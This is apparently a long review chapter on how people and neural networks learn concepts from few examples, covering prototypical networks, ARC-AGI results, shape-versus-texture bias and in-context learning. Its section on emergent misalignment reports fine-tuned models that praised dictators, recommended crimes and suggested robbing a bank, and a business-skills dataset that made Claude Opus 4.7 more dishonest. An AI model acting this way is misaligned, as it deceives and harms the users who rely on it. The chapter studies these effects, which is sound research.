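The best network in the review had an error rate of only 1.5% on characters from the same alphabet, lower than that of the people in the 2015 study. But its training had included rotated characters and distorted copies of the images. Lake and colleagues objected that most people know only one or a few alphabets, so a network that needs thousands of characters is not learning as people do. This is a fair point about efficiency, but adults also have decades of experience with other shapes, and that experience is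 hard to convert into a number of alphabets.

Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) wrote in *OmniPrint* that recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot's usual classification task. It had become too easy to be useful, so they built a harder set of printed characters to replace it. *The Omniglot challenge* also set the goal of a single model that could recognise characters, divide them into strokes, draw new examples and invent new characters, but no new method had attempted all four tasks by 2019.

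### Comparing examples in a learned representation

A prototypical network converts each labelled example into a representation, then averages the representations in each category to get that category's prototype. It assigns each new item to the category with the nearest prototype. If a category has only one example, that example's representation is the prototype.

A simplified example with two-number representations shows the method. Suppose two photographs of coatis, relatives of the raccoon, have the representations (1, 2) and (3, 2). Their prototype is (2, 2). Two photographs of numbats, small Australian marsupials, have the representations (6, 5) and (8, 3), so their prototype is (7, 4). A new photograph at (4, 2) has a squared distance of 4 from the coati prototype and 13 from the numbat prototype, so the method labels it a coati.

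Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (2022), tested how well this works with photographs. They used a network that had learned to name 1,000 categories, such as bees and acorns, and gave it 1,000 new ones without changing its weights. For each pair of new categories, it had to decide which of the two a photograph belonged to. It was right 92.0% of the time after one example of each and 98.6% after five. (Guessing would be right half the time, so these figures are not comparable with those for Omniglot.)

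The same procedure did little better than guessing when it used an untrained network, and it was only 66% accurate when it compared the pixels directly. Averaging and measuring distances are simple operations, so the trained network's success must come mostly from its representation. The network had learned that representation from bees, acorns and other familiar things, but it also separated coatis from numbats.

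A name could even replace the example. Sorscher and colleagues took representations of words from a model that had learned which words occur near each other in text. They used the 1,000 familiar categories to learn how to rotate, shift and scale these representations to line up with those of the photographs. A prototype made from a new category's name alone then gave 93.4% accuracy, slightly better than one made from a single photograph.

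### What determines the number of errors?

The representations of all possible photographs of coatis form a cloud of points, and those of numbats form another. Sorscher and colleagues worked out how the shapes and positions of two clouds, *a* and *b*, determine how often this method gives a member of *a* the wrong label. The error rate depends on five things:

- **Distance**, written ‖Δx₀‖². This is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds, divided by the average squared distance of *a*'s points from their own centre.
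- **Relative spread**, written R_b²/R_a². It is 1 if the clouds are equally spread out.
- **Dimensions**, written D_a. This measures how many directions cloud *a* spreads in. If it spreads equally in ten directions and not at all in others, D_a is 10. If one direction accounts for most of the spread, D_a is close to 1.
- **Overlap**, written ‖Δx₀·U_a‖² and ‖Δx₀·U_b‖². This is large when a cloud spreads along the line that joins the two centres.
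- **The number of examples** of each category, *m*.

Leaving out some smaller terms, they combine as follows:

SNR_a = ½ × [‖Δx₀‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/*m*] ÷ √[1/(D_a × *m*) + ‖Δx₀·U_b‖²/*m* + ‖Δx₀·U_a‖²]

The error rate is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The error rate is 50% at a ratio of 0, 16% at 1 and 2.3% at 2.

The formula becomes much simpler if the clouds are equally spread out and do not overlap along the line between their centres. The term for relative spread is then zero, as are both overlap terms, which leaves:

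SNR_a = ½ × ‖Δx₀‖² × √(D_a × *m*)

Suppose ‖Δx₀‖² is 0.5, so the centres are closer to each other than a typical photograph is to the centre of its own cloud. With 36 dimensions and one example, the ratio is ½ × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5. With five examples, it is 1.5 × √5, or about 3.35.

| Dimensions | Errors with one example of each | Errors with five examples of each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 13% |
| 16 | 16% | 1.3% |
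| 36 | 6.7% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.6% | Almost none |

In this simple case, doubling the number of dimensions helps exactly as much as doubling the number of examples. The clouds in the trained network had about 35 dimensions, so the third row is the most realistic.

Many dimensions help because they make the distances between points vary less. Suppose the average squared distance of a point from the centre of its cloud is 1. The squared distance between a new coati and the one labelled coati is then 2 on average, because both are off-centre. The average squared distance between the new coati and the labelled numbat is 2.5. This difference of 0.5 is the same in any number of dimensions. In a few dimensions, however, the labelled coati may easily lie on the opposite side of the cloud from the new one, which makes the distance between them much larger than usual. In many dimensions, two points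 are almost never off-centre in the same direction or in opposite directions. Their distance therefore stays close to the average, and a small difference between the averages is enough to tell a coati from a numbat.

More dimensions help only if the same total spread is divided among more directions. If the representation included more irrelevant details, such as the weather in each photograph, the spread would grow and the distance between the centres would shrink relative to it.

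### Why real categories are harder

In the experiment with photographs, errors fell from 8.0% with one example to 1.4% with five, a much smaller improvement than in the third row of the table. One likely reason is that the clouds overlap. Suppose that 2% of each cloud's spread lies along the line between the centres, and everything else is as in that row. The formula then gives about 13% errors with one example and 3% with five. More examples locate the centres more precisely but don't reduce the overlap, so the error rate never falls below about 0.6%.

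A different problem arises when one category is more varied than the other. When a network had one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, it labelled 87% of the prairie gentians correctly but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. A single example of a varied category is likely to lie far from the centre, so many members of that category are nearer to the example of the more compact one. The method cannot correct for this, because it cannot estimate how varied a category is from one example. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that people may use categories they already know to form expectations about how varied a new one will be.

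The theory also bears on an old dispute in psychology about whether people store an average for each category or remember individual examples. Laboratory experiments had favoured individual examples, but they mostly used artificial shapes that varied in only a few ways, and participants saw many of them. Sorscher and colleagues found that comparing a new item with its nearest stored example works better under those conditions. With natural photographs and few examples, comparing it with the average works better, and the number of examples needed for the nearest-example method to overtake it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

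Sorscher and colleagues also applied the method to recordings from 168 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques shown pictures from 64 categories. After five examples, the method was right 84% of the time, compared with 93% for the trained network on the same pictures. The monkeys' neurons therefore carry enough information for the method to work. But a computer did the averaging, so the brain may learn differently.

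Brains and networks also seem to separate categories differently. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found from brain scans that some regions of the human visual cortex supported more accurate classification than others mainly because the centres of the clouds were further apart. In most layers of artificial networks, accuracy improved mainly because the clouds had more dimensions.

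In all these tests, the learner is given two or more categories and has to choose which one a new item belongs to. A child who hears a Dalmatian called a "fep" has a harder task, because there is no rival category to compare. The child can't work out whether terriers are feps too from the distance between a terrier and that Dalmatian. Neither the geometric theory nor the original Omniglot test addresses how broadly a new word applies.

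### Where does a good representation come from?

One way to get a good representation is to train a network on many small versions of the task, called episodes. In each episode, the network gets one or a few labelled examples from each of a few randomly chosen categories. It then classifies further items from those categories, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The next episode uses different categories, so memorising the answers does not help. After tens of thousands of episodes, the network can often classify items from categories that were not in its training. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

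The other way is to train a network on one broad task, as with the network that named bees and acorns. Nobody had trained it to learn from few examples. Sorscher and colleagues found that such networks were better at learning new categories when they had trained on more categories. Some networks trained without category labels also did well.

The results on Omniglot suggest that training on episodes is not what matters most. On the original task, the prototypical network trained on episodes had an error rate of 13.7%, compared with 13.5% for the ordinary network trained to name characters. With five alphabets, the error rates were about 30% and 23%. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of episodes. Still, extra training characters cut the prototypical network's errors by more than half, which suggests that variety in the training data matters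 a lot.

### How language models learn from a prompt

A large language model can learn a new category from labelled examples in its prompt, although it is trained mostly to predict the next word of ordinary text. Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the features of training data that produce this ability. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of Omniglot characters and labels. Each sequence ended with a character that the network had to label.

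The network could do this in two ways. It could remember from training which label went with which character, or it could look for a similar character earlier in the sequence and copy its label. The researchers tested for the second ability with characters that had not appeared in training. They found that three features of the data encouraged it:

- **Items came in bursts.** A rare surname, for example, may occur ten times in one newspaper article and then not again for months.
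- **There were many rare classes.** It is hard to memorise thousands of things that each appear only a few times.
- **Labels changed their meaning.** The word "she" refers to different people in different stories, so a reader has to work out each time who it is.

In each case, earlier items in the sequence are more useful than long-term memory. Data that encouraged learning from the sequence tended to weaken memory for fixed labels, but a network could have both abilities if a few classes were very common and many were rare. Word frequencies in natural languages follow this pattern.

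The same data did not produce in-context learning in recurrent networks, an older type that reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can compare the current item directly with each earlier one, which may be why it developed in-context learning. The experiments make it plausible that language models learn in context because of features of ordinary text, but large models may also acquire the ability for other reasons. Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in similar small transformers, in-context learning sometimes emerged and then faded as training continued, and the networks came to rely on memory instead.

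A language model can also be trained specifically to learn new words. Wang, Jiang, Linzen and Lake (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, took several sentences that used the same word and replaced the word with a placeholder. The model read some of the sentences and had to produce another in which the placeholder fitted. The researchers repeated this with many words. Models trained this way from scratch, on a child-sized amount of speech to children, learned new words about as well as a large language model trained on far more text. The same exercise also improved language models that were already trained.

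This exercise included only words that people use, so a model trained on it can learn what such words tend to mean as well as how to use context. The model gets no practice with words like "emerose", and its success with ordinary words depends partly on new words being like the ones it was trained on.

### Learning a rule from a few puzzles

The best-known current test of learning from few examples is the ARC-AGI series, started by François Chollet. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver has to find the rule that turns each "before" into its "after" and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering earlier answers helps little.

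Machines now solve most of these puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the competition's winning system scored 91.25% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that three other teams passed 85%. The results came out in December 2026. The winning systems can all run offline.

One of the strong entries revives the idea behind Bayesian Program Learning, which is to explain examples by finding a program that could have produced them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model write programs that turn the first grid of each pair into the second. They test these programs on the examples, and another step reviews and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Researchers gave the 2015 method for handwritten characters a vocabulary of strokes, while a language model can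 draw on a general programming language and what it has learned from text and code.

Two systems without a large language model's training scored much lower, which shows how much this earlier learning contributes. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), searched for short programs without using a neural network and scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. According to Faisal, a small network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

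ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with unfamiliar games that have no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of these games. Faisal gives the latest results for three leading models, including scores in two setups for two of them. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other setup also preserves its earlier reasoning.

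| Model | Standard setup | With earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the columns makes sense because the model's weights stay the same during the game. What it learns about the rules exists only in its notes and reasoning, so when it loses some of those, it loses some of what it has learned. These models can also learn quickly. ARC Prize found that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It did this by writing down the game's rules in its own shorthand and using them to plan.

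Current systems can therefore match or beat people at finding some kinds of rule from very few examples. But ARC puzzles are unusually favorable to a learner, because every puzzle has a rule and its designers chose the examples to let people find it. A visitor who meets one obese member of a tribe can't assume that there is a rule to find or that the example was chosen to reveal it.

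## Which pattern does a neural network carry over when its examples fit several?

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from elephants using photographs in which every cat has fur and every elephant has wrinkled grey skin. A rule based on the animals' outlines would label every photograph correctly, and so would a rule based on their skin. The rules disagree only about cases like an animal with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, which none of the photographs show.

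Like someone who has seen only green emeralds before *t*, the network has examples that fit both rules equally well. Its inductive bias determines which rule it carries over, and that bias may come from its architecture (how its parts connect), its earlier training, or the method that adjusts its weights.

### Simple in which description?

Neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. This surprised statisticians, who usually took a perfect fit as a sign that a learner had picked up chance features of its sample. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that the older theory of machine learning guarantees success on new data only if the learner chooses from a limited set of functions. This guarantee does not cover large networks, which can represent so many functions that they can fit even random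 labels. Many researchers now argue that training favours the simplest of the functions that fit.

For example, suppose a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, outputs *a* × *s* + *b* × *t*, where *s* is 1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's, and *t* is 1 for fur and −1 for an elephant's skin. The output should be 1 for cats and −1 for elephants. Since *s* and *t* always agree in the training photographs, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The network could therefore go by outline alone (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) or by skin alone (*a* = 0, *b* = 1).

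The usual training method starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In simple networks like this one, it provably ends with the lowest *a*² + *b*² among the weights that fit the examples. Here both weights are ½, so a cat with an elephant's skin gets an output of 0, which favors neither class.

Suppose we record fur as 10 and elephant skin as −10. The photographs have not changed, but a perfect fit now requires *a* + 10*b* = 1, and the smallest weights are *a* = 1/101 and *b* = 10/101. The output for the cat with an elephant's skin is 1/101 − 100/101, or about −0.98, so the network classifies it as an elephant. If we had recorded the outline on the larger scale instead, the output would have been about 0.98 and the network would have classified it as a cat.

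Training therefore favors small weights, but which rule has small weights depends on how we describe the photographs. Goodman made the same point about people who grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen".

Another common measure of a function's simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that calculates it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that a preference for small weights is already a strong preference for functions with short programs. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could choose a language that makes any given function look simple on finite data. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a language that has the function 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy* built in instead of multiplication. In that language, multiplying two numbers takes a longer program than calculating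 this function.

A program can translate one language into another, so the shortest programs for the same rule in two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator. This difference matters less as we collect data that separate two rules. But if both rules fit every example, as green and grue do before *t*, the difference can still determine which one we choose, however many examples we have.

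Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of an individual function, which no theorem connects with success on new data. The older theory's theorems connect that success with a limited set of functions. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of good method. This criticism seems right, but the assumption could still be true. A preference for small weights could work well because photographs and text happen to be encoded in ways that suit the regularities in the world.

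A simple rule may also be a shortcut that fails outside the training data. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features as their data grew, once the better predictions outweighed the added complexity. More data can cause this shift only if the shortcut predicts some of the new data poorly, so a million more photographs of furry cats would not stop a network from identifying cats by their fur.

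The rules that work may not be the ones that seem natural to us. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs, too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassified them, for example by mistaking a dog for a cat. They then trained a new network on these photographs, labelled with the first network's mistaken answers. The new network correctly recognised many cats in unaltered photographs, so the patterns people couldn't see were projectable. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) compares the features that networks use with Goodman's predicates.

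### Texture or shape?

Researchers can tell which rule a network has learned by testing it on cases where the rules give different answers. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to give the animal or object in one picture the surface texture of another. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 classes and left out the 80 in which shape and texture belonged to the same class. They then took the answers from people and networks that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated what share matched the shape.

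People went by shape rather than texture 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, did so only 22% of the time, although it was good at recognising ordinary photographs. Training the same network on pictures whose textures were no longer a clue to their class raised the figure to 81%. The network's preference for texture therefore came partly from the ordinary photographs it had been trained on, in which texture was a clue to class.

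Vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, rely more on shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave several of them the same pictures with a list of possible answers. The models went by shape between 53% and 74% of the time. Rewording the question moved one model's figure to as low as 49% or as high as 72%, but could not make it rely on shape as much as people do.

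In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested current models that anyone can download on seven other conflicts. For example, they placed two objects side by side, wrote the name of one object across a picture of another, or combined the coarse outlines of one picture with the fine detail of another. They also asked more than 54,000 people about the same pictures. The table gives results for people and for Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, first with a neutral question and then with prompts that told the model which cue to use.

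| Conflict | People who chose the first cue | Model, neutral question | Model, told to use the first cue | Model, told to use the second cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right object | 51% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictured object or written name | 68% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Foreground or background | 60% | 52% | 76% | 68% |
| Coarse outlines or fine detail | 80% | 44% | 57% | 67% |

The last two columns show how often the model followed the prompt. It could switch completely between left and right, but often failed to go by coarse outlines when told to. Prompts tended to fail for cues that were hard to recover from what the image network passes to the language model, and a learner can't project a feature that its representation barely contains.

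Examples worked much worse than instructions, and Gemma-4-12B did not learn the rule its examples illustrated. With a neutral question, it chose the upper of two objects 69% of the time. After five examples in which the upper object was the right answer, it chose the upper one only 8% of the time. After five examples in which the lower object was right, it chose the lower one 93% of the time.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

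Language models have the same problem with text. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one test, all the texts labelled 1 were favourable film reviews and all those labelled 0 were unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for the reviewer's opinion or for the subject. The researchers then gave the models 1,200 new texts for which the two rules gave different answers, such as favourable restaurant reviews.

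Both versions of GPT-3 were much more likely to use the opinion a text expressed than its subject, length, punctuation or the presence of a particular word. They differed on tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The original GPT-3 tended to use superficial features, such as how many words the sentences shared. The version further trained to follow instructions tended to use the meaning. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from the versions' earlier training.

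Si and colleagues next tried to make the models use the less usual feature. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful labels such as "short" and "long", added an instruction, explained the answer to each example, or replaced half the examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule. The table shows how often the models then followed the intended rule, averaged over all tasks.

| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained to follow instructions |
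|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 31% |
| Meaningful labels | 63% | 55% |
| Instruction | 45% | 55% |
| Explanations | 61% | 64% |
| Eight unambiguous examples | 66% | 52% |

Instructions made a large difference only to the model trained to follow them, and even its average score rose to little more than half. The effect also depended on the feature. When this model had to sort pairs of sentences by whether they came from government documents or fiction, an instruction raised its score from 29% to 71%, and meaningful labels raised it to 96%. When it had to sort them by whether the sentences shared words, an instruction lowered its score from 39% to 35%.

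Eight clear counterexamples should have been enough to eliminate the unintended rule but were not, which suggests that the models were partly recognising a familiar task instead of working out the rule from the examples. GPT-3 is old and its successors follow instructions far better, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. But Gemma-4-12B's difficulty with the upper and lower objects shows that examples can still fail to convey a rule.

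### Do language models project properties as people do?

In these tests the model had to work out what a label covers. Other researchers have studied how language models project properties, with the kinds of argument psychologists use, such as "Robins have this property, so all birds have it."

People find it more likely that all birds have an unfamiliar property when robins have it than when penguins do. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested whether language models do the same. The models' judgments matched people's modestly. In 2022 Kanishka Misra, Julia Rayz and Allyson Ettinger taught language models that certain animals had an invented property. The models tended to extend it to other animals in the same category. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) tested how four models extend a property from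 a class, such as mammals, to a member, such as dogs. Category membership and similarity both affected how readily the models did this, as they do in people.

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), by Simon Han, Keith Ransom, Andrew Perfors and Charles Kemp, compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arguments about 24 mammals, 24 birds and 24 vehicles. The people and models chose the stronger of two arguments in one experiment and rated single arguments in the other. GPT-3.5 differed from people in many ways, while GPT-4 mostly followed the same patterns as people. The main exception was that people sometimes find an argument weaker when it includes more evidence, and GPT-4 did not reproduce this. For example, people who hear that crows and peacocks have a property are less willing to believe that all birds have it if they also hear that rabbits do.

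These similarities are not very surprising, because the models learned from text that people wrote, and that text records which predicates people have projected. A model trained on millions of sentences about what birds do and what metals are like has therefore acquired something close to Goodman's entrenchment. This helps explain why models tend not to project "emerose", but it also means they are likely to share mistakes that are common in the text.

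Researchers use invented words to keep a model from just remembering an answer, but these words can still carry unwanted associations. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a study of how property projection develops during training, used invented animals with invented properties. One of the names, "cokol", turned out to resemble *sokol*, the Czech word for falcon.

Language models can also broaden generalisations when they summarise them. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared nearly 5,000 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when asked to be accurate, most of the models produced broader conclusions than those in the texts. A typical change turned a statement about the patients in one study into a generic statement about a treatment. The odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human writers. This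 could mislead many readers, since people who read that lorches have purple feathers assume that nearly all do.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it happened in 20% of answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and in 6% of answers to 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

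Betley and colleagues did not see this behaviour when they trained the model on secure code. It also largely disappeared when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained in this way still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, so they had learned the same skill without the wider change in behaviour. However, a small part of that change came back when a prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class.

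The training examples fit both a narrow rule, to write flawed code, and a broad one, to act against the user's interests. The size principle favours the narrow rule only if the choice of examples depends on the rule. For instance, 6,000 Dalmatians would convince a child that "fep" means Dalmatians if they were chosen as examples of the word. But fine-tuning of this kind usually scores a model only on its answers, not on the requests. Both rules predict flawed code in response to a request for code, so the 6,000 requests for code are no evidence for the narrow one. Which rule the model learns depends on the biases it had before it saw the examples.

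Data other than flawed code can have this effect. For the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Wrong answers in any of these areas made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

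The broad change can also be harmless. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to give outdated names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by naming the telegraph as an important recent invention. Its training examples fitted both a rule about bird names and a rule about the period when those names were normal.

A model may not take on the character that would best explain its examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) trained one version of a model to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and another to name teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Instead, their political answers changed in much the same way, and both versions expressed more support for gun rights and for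 abortion. They may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do.

Experts also find such effects hard to predict. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers read sets of training examples and guessed which of eight behaviours each set would produce. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Many of the side effects were small, and some did not reappear in repeat training runs.

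### Why does the broad rule win?

In 2026 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argued that training finds the broad rule more easily than the narrow one. They first showed that a model can learn the narrow rule. When they penalised any change in its answers on other subjects, it gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. Without this penalty, training led to the broad rule, which fitted the examples better for the same amount of change in the weights. Random disturbances to the weights also degraded it less.

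This is another case of the preference for small weights. If a model already represents harmfulness strongly, as our toy network did with fur on the larger scale, a small change is enough to make it harmful in general. Making it harmful only about medicine takes a larger change. "Harmful about medicine" may therefore be the more complicated conclusion in the model's terms, even though it seems more modest to us. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also looked for narrower solutions by varying how the training proceeded, but found no strong ones that fitted the examples equally well.

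Other researchers have looked for what the model already represents before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's representations. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced similar features in other models to web texts about villains and domination. These findings fit the persona selection model, a theory that language models learn to imitate many characters from text and that later training selects among them. Under this theory, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) explains, flawed code is a sign that the assistant is a malicious or sarcastic character. The theory accounts well for the security course, because someone who writes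 flawed code for a class need not be malicious.

Nadaf's experiments give this account some causal support. In a model with 14 billion weights, Nadaf found a part of the representation that already distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones before any harmful training. Removing that part throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made no difference. But removing the identified part also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, so the result does not show that only the broad effect depends on this part. The security-course version of the insecure code also failed to protect this model. After training on it, 4.5% to 8% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the ordinary version.

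Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question was from the training examples in the original model's representation. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. A model that had been told to be evil showed no such pattern, and the researchers reject the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil character. When they rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average, although the content was the same.

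These results are good evidence against a complete change of character, but they are consistent with a weaker version of the persona account, in which the training examples bring out a character more strongly in some situations than in others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives this version some support, finding that what a model learns in one context spreads more widely when the model represents that context as close to its usual character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the explanation remains open.

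### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with insecure code on GPT-4o and 12 other models, using secure code for comparison. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Each of the other models was trained twice. Only two of them, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The change usually came late in training, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

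Training data for real products are usually more varied than the data in these experiments, which may weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on an equal mix of ordinary conversations and bad advice, and only one became noticeably misaligned, in 18% of its answers. Small details can also distort the results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples corrected a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data.

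Broad effects may still vary regularly with narrow ones. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that how often a model showed a trait on the training subject predicted how often it showed it elsewhere, and that the relationship was similar across model families. Gentler training reduced the broad effect mainly by weakening the narrow one. For unsafe behaviour, changing only the later layers worked better, because the model still learned the behaviour but carried less of it over to other subjects.

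### Anthropic's argument about rules

Good behaviour can spread as well. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites evidence that training a model on specific good traits can improve its behaviour broadly. Developers therefore have to consider what else a model might learn from their examples of good conduct.

Anthropic used this idea to explain why its constitution for Claude relies more on judgement than on rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, accept that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to argue a model out of. They keep a few absolute prohibitions for these reasons. But they think unexplained rules tend to generalise worse than judgement combined with a small number of rules that the model understands. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help, which might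 teach Claude to put covering itself first. Anthropic therefore explains its reasons. According to its *Claude's new constitution*, models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways if they are to use good judgement in new situations.

This is the company's reasoning. The constitution calls it Anthropic's "present understanding" and reports no test of the rule about professional help. The experiment with the security course gives it some support, because the apparent reason for a behaviour affected what else the model learned. But that experiment used flawed code, and a rule that is merely too cautious might have much weaker effects or none. Ye and colleagues report a closer case from Anthropic's own training, in which a dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. The company discovered this only after releasing the model.

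## Which concepts can AI models be expected to acquire reliably?

A language model may be able to explain what a promise is and pick out the broken promises in a story, and yet break a promise it has just made. Whether it has acquired the concept of a promise depends on what we mean by acquiring a concept. We could mean any of these:

- The model represents the concept, so its representations of kept promises differ in some regular way from its representations of broken ones.
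- A few labels are enough to pick the concept out, so someone who marks ten promises as kept or broken can use the model's representations to sort the rest.
- The concept guides what the model does in situations unlike those in its training.

A model that represents a concept also represents many others, and several of them may fit the same ten labelled examples. Even a concept that is easy to pick out may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

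### Why different learners might share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, think that people and AI models already share many concepts and ask when this is guaranteed. The case for expecting it starts from how people learn words:

1. People learn what a word means from a handful of examples, sometimes just one.
2. A handful of examples carries far too little information to choose among all the classes the word could name.
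3. Learners must therefore do nearly all the work before they hear the word, by noticing patterns in the world.
4. Other learners in the same world can notice the same patterns.
5. Different learners, including AI models, should therefore end up with much the same concepts.

An example shows why the second step is right. Suppose a child knows of 100 objects, and a new word could apply to any set of them. Each object is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2^100 possible sets, or about 10^30. Learning whether the word applies to one more object halves the number of possible sets, so 2^95 remain after five labels. To narrow them down to one, the child would need a label for every object, and would then have nothing left to infer.

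A teacher can convey more by choosing the examples, as under the size principle. But there are only 100^5, or ten billion, ways to point at five of 100 objects in turn, so even a perfect code could not distinguish all 10^30 sets. Real children have far more possible meanings to choose from. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a child who sees pictures made of a million bits and treats every way of dividing the pictures into two groups as a possible meaning of a word. That child would need more examples than there are atoms in the known universe.

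The counting is sound, but it establishes only that a learner needs a strong inductive bias. That bias could come from patterns in the world, as the third step assumes. It could also come from an innate sense of similarity, from what people need to do with things, or from how adults teach.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics is about latent variables, which a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. They call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions:

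- Mediation: once we know the latent variable, one part of the system tells us nothing more about the others.
- Redundancy: any one part is enough to work out the latent variable.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. We can work out the temperature from either of two portions of the gas that are far apart. Once we know it, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion doesn't help us predict those in the other.

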